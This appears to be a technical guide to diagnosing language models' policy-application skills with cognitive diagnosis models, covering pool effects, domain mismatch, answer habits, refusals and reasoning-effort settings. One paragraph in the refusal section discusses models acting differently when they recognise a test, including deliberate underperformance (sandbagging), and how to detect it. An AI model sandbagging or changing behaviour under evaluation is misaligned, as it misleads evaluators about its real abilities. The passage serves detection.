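A stronger pool of language models raises the standard for having a skill, so it can reverse a diagnosis even when the model's answers stay the same. Suppose this language model gets 13 of 20 interaction items right. In a weak pool, the diagnosis model finds two groups with success rates of 30% and 70%, and that score is 161 times as likely if the language model has the skill as if it lacks it. In a stronger pool, the groups' success rates are 60% and 95%, and the same score is more than 5,000 times as likely if the language model lacks the skill.

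Bolt and Kim found this pattern in real data in *Parameter Invariance and Skill Attribute Continuity in the DINA Model* (2018). When they applied DINA to skills that come in degrees, populations with higher ability tended to have higher thresholds for mastery. They warn that this undermines measures of growth. The warning applies to anyone who refits a diagnosis each year to the newest language models, because an older model could be reclassified as lacking a skill even though the model hasn't changed.

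To check for this, the evaluator can fit the diagnosis model separately to the weaker and stronger halves of the pool, include some mid-ability language models in both, and see whether those models' profiles differ between the two fits. The evaluator can also fit a version with continuous ability scales and the same Q-matrix, then use AIC, BIC and predictions of held-back answers to compare how well the two versions describe the data.

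Liu and Bian (2021), in *Model Selection for Cogitative Diagnostic Analysis of the Reading Comprehension Test*, made this comparison with 3,077 schoolchildren's answers to 30 reading questions. The continuous version fitted better than two versions that treat each skill as present or absent. It also classified simulated test-takers more accurately, but it had an advantage there because Liu and Bian generated the simulated answers from a continuous model. The result with real answers is better evidence, at least for reading. If the continuous version also fits the marketplace data better, the evaluator should either report each skill as a degree or estimate the slip and guess rates from one pool and reuse them for later language models.

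### Skills that don't carry over between domains

A middling score can also be the average of two very different scores. A language model might get nine of ten exceptions right in knife listings and four of ten in refunds. The Q-matrix has one interaction column for both, so the diagnosis depends on how much of the test covers each subject.

Statisticians use a related check, called differential item functioning, to find items that equally able test-takers from different groups pass at different rates. In their audit of HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues sorted language models into three bands of refusal ability and compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's within each band. To decide how large a difference was worth flagging, they simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which the developers didn't differ.

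For domains, the evaluator needs the same items in several versions. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with languages in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, giving the same harmful requests in ten languages to 61 language model configurations. Their statistical model separates a language model's general safety, its particular weakness in a language, the difficulty of a request, the overall difficulty of the language, and any extra difficulty a request has in a particular language. To keep the languages comparable, they chose the 40 requests with the most similar results across languages and assumed almost no extra difficulty for these.

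Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, which is usually expected to be the safest language. A single score would have hidden this pattern. Some of the largest differences on individual requests came from severe mistranslations, so a flagged item may just be badly translated.

The marketplace evaluator can write three versions of an item with the same pattern of ban, exception and precedence, one about a knife listing, one about a medicine listing and one about a refund. If nearly every language model scores differently on just one version, that version probably has a fault or is harder. If some language models do well on knives and badly on refunds while others do the reverse, the interaction skill should have a separate column for each domain. This takes a lot of work, because each new column needs its own single-skill items. If the marketplace uses the language model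 only for listings, testing only listings takes less work.

### Language models with a favourite answer

Language model E asks for information about every listing, whatever the record contains. If the evaluator didn't write contrast pairs, "ask" is the correct decision on all 30 items that require sufficiency judgment and on none of the other 30, so E gets 30 out of 60. E has none of the three skills, but with a slip of 0.10, a guess of 0.30 and a uniform prior, DINA gives a probability above 99.9% that it has sufficiency judgment and neither of the others.

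The evaluator then replaces half of the 30 items with partners whose blank field can't change the decision. E still asks every time and gets five of the ten sufficiency-only items right. The evidence is now 69 to 1 against E having sufficiency judgment.

Balanced pairs work best when the evaluator also counts separately how often the language model decides when it should have asked and how often it asks when it should have decided. E never makes the first error and makes the second 15 times. A language model that never asks gets the same score, but makes the first error 15 times and never makes the second. One that asks in 14 of the 15 open cases and 6 of the 15 settled ones can evidently tell them apart to some extent, but leans towards asking.

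The last of these may need only a change of instructions. DecisionPivot offers some evidence that a model can have a skill that its habits keep it from using. Zhuang and colleagues compared the probabilities that Perplexity Decider gave to "yes" in 2,400 pairs of yes-or-no items. It gave the higher probability to the item whose correct answer was "yes" in 92.3% of pairs, but answered both items correctly in only 74.1%. In the remaining pairs that it ranked correctly, about 18% of the total, it gave both items the same answer. It was better at telling the cases apart than its decisions suggested, though a tiny difference in probability may be of little practical use.

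If the evaluator can't see a model's probabilities, they can show it both records of a pair together and ask which one needs more information. A tendency to request more information can't help the model answer correctly, but a tendency to pick the first option could, so the evaluator should vary the order of the records.

### Refusing and holding back

A language model may be able to work out the right decision but refuse to give it. If the marketplace's interaction items are about knives and its sufficiency items are about garden chairs, a language model that avoids talking about weapons will seem to lack the interaction skill.

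The scorer should record a refusal as its own outcome, because counting refusals as failures makes reluctance look like inability, and leaving them out may remove the hardest cases. Zhang and colleagues leave refusals out of SafePyramid's scores and rank GPT-5.5 first, with an average matching rate of 54.2%. Counting refusals as failures would lower that rate to about 49.9% and put Kimi K2.6, which refused less often, narrowly first. Kimi would fall from 52.3% to 50.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 52.9% to 50.2%.

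An evaluator can test whether a refusal hides a skill by keeping the structure of the rules and changing the subject. For example, a ban on knives with an exception for verified sellers becomes a ban on used mattresses with the same exception. If the language model applies the mattress rules correctly, it can combine the rules, and its operator needs to fix the refusals.

Conversely, a language model that seems to refuse a request may not have understood it. Zhang, Patel and colleagues considered whether this explained why Grok models seemed safer in less widely used languages than in English. They had another language model check the responses, and it found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of them. Correcting for these changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point, so incomprehension did not explain the difference.

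A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It might be more careful than usual, or it might deliberately do badly (sandbagging). The evaluator can run the same cases in the format of real listings, without words such as "benchmark" or "test item", and compare the results with a hand-checked sample of decisions from live use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discuss statistics that flag improbable answer patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, which can help the evaluator choose results to examine more closely. A mismatch between test and live results doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive, since the live cases may be easier.

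If a different prompt brings out a skill that seemed missing, the evaluator can say that the language model has the skill under that prompt. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, because a prompt nobody has tried might bring it out.

### The profile belongs to a setup

Many language models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on SafePyramid at the lowest and highest settings they compared. The higher setting raised the model's matching rate by 5.5 percentage points on policies with interacting rules and by 14.5 points on policies with an invented framework, but it made little difference where each rule stood alone.

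This could mean extra reasoning helps more with combining rules than with finding them. But the policies with interacting rules are also much longer, so the model may have used the extra reasoning to search them. The cases with invented frameworks are longer still, so length may also explain part of the larger gain there.

Tools had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample of 900 cases, both alone and inside Claude Code, a program that lets a language model work through a task in steps. With Claude Code, the model's matching rate rose from 74.2% to 75.5% on single rules, from 52.6% to 62.0% on interacting rules, and from 35.4% to 42.6% on invented frameworks. GLM-5.3 also did better with more effort on a 1,296-item subset of DecisionPivot, where it answered every item correctly in 81.5% of contrast groups at its lowest effort and in 93.5% at a higher one.

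A marketplace that checks every listing will probably want a cheap, fast setting. SafePyramid's main results come from each language model's strongest available setting, so they may overstate how well the models would do there. The evaluator should test the setup the marketplace will run and publish the version, prompt, tools and reasoning effort next to the profile. Testing a second effort level is also worthwhile. If A lacks the interaction skill at low effort but has it at high effort, its operator could send only listings with exceptions to the slower setting.

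Two setups of one language model can have separate profiles, but the evaluator shouldn't count them as independent members of the pool.

### Borrowing a benchmark

Retrofitting means fitting a diagnosis model to a test built for another purpose. Coates (2026), in *Are attributes in “true” diagnostic classification modelling studies theoretically distinct*, reviews the debate about it in education, where retrofitted studies outnumber those with purpose-built tests. Critics argue that a test designed to measure one overall ability may contain little information about separate skills. Its items are also fixed, so some skills will have too few of them. They say the model therefore tends to fit poorly. They add that the resulting skills may be of little use to a teacher, and that researchers seldom make enough effort to confirm them.

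Sun and Yin report that researchers often drop a skill from the Q-matrix when it has too few items, even if it is important. Coates describes researchers merging skills that always occur together. Evaluators may be tempted to do either with a policy benchmark. If every item requires identification, for example, an evaluator might merge it with interaction into "rule application". A's operator then couldn't tell from the profile whether to improve the search or simplify the exceptions.

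Defenders of retrofitting accept most of these limits but argue that imperfect feedback can still help students. Coates also cites a guide to doing it well, which notes that a diagnosis classifies test-takers more accurately on a skill if some items test that skill alone. Coates himself argues that broad skills such as "algebra" don't differ in kind from narrow ones such as converting a whole number to a fraction, since even narrow ones have parts. He still thinks broad skills suit only a limited range of assessments.

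For language models, the critics are right to object to using a whole benchmark as it stands, but their objections are weaker against reusing its individual items. An item about a baggage fee requires the same skills regardless of who wrote it or why. If two annotators can agree on which skills an item requires and confirm its answer key, it can go into a new test. The evaluator can then write the missing single-skill items and run them on the same language models, which is much easier than retesting thousands of pupils.

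Before fitting a diagnostic model, the evaluator should check whether the benchmark's items can distinguish between different combinations of skills, and leave the result blank for any skill the items don't test. If nearly every language model then appears to have all the skills or none, the benchmark may have too few items that can tell the skills apart.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try first |
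|---|---|---|
| One item has a much higher slip than others of its type | Untagged skill, wrong answer key, unclear wording | Reread the item, then rerun it with the suspected step done for the language model |
| One item has an unusually high guess | Unneeded skill in its row, or a shortcut to the answer | Remove the tag or add a contrast pair |
| Residuals correlate among items with the same policy or template | Shared text, long context, untagged skill | Rewrite one of the items with a different policy |
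| Many scores on one skill are in the middle, or profiles change with the pool | Mastery by degrees, or two skills in one column | Compare a continuous version |
| A language model has a skill in one domain and lacks it in another | Domain-specific mastery, or a faulty version of the items | Compare matched items across domains |
| A language model gives the same decision to nearly every item | Answer habit | Balance the correct decisions and count both kinds of error |
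| Failures gather on sensitive subjects | Refusal | Keep the rules and change the subject |
| Test results differ from live use | Different prompt, tools or effort; easier live cases; behaviour that changes under evaluation | Run the same cases in the live setup |
| Nearly every language model has all the skills or none | Too few single-skill items, or skills that occur together in the pool | Count the rows in the Q-matrix and add single-skill items |
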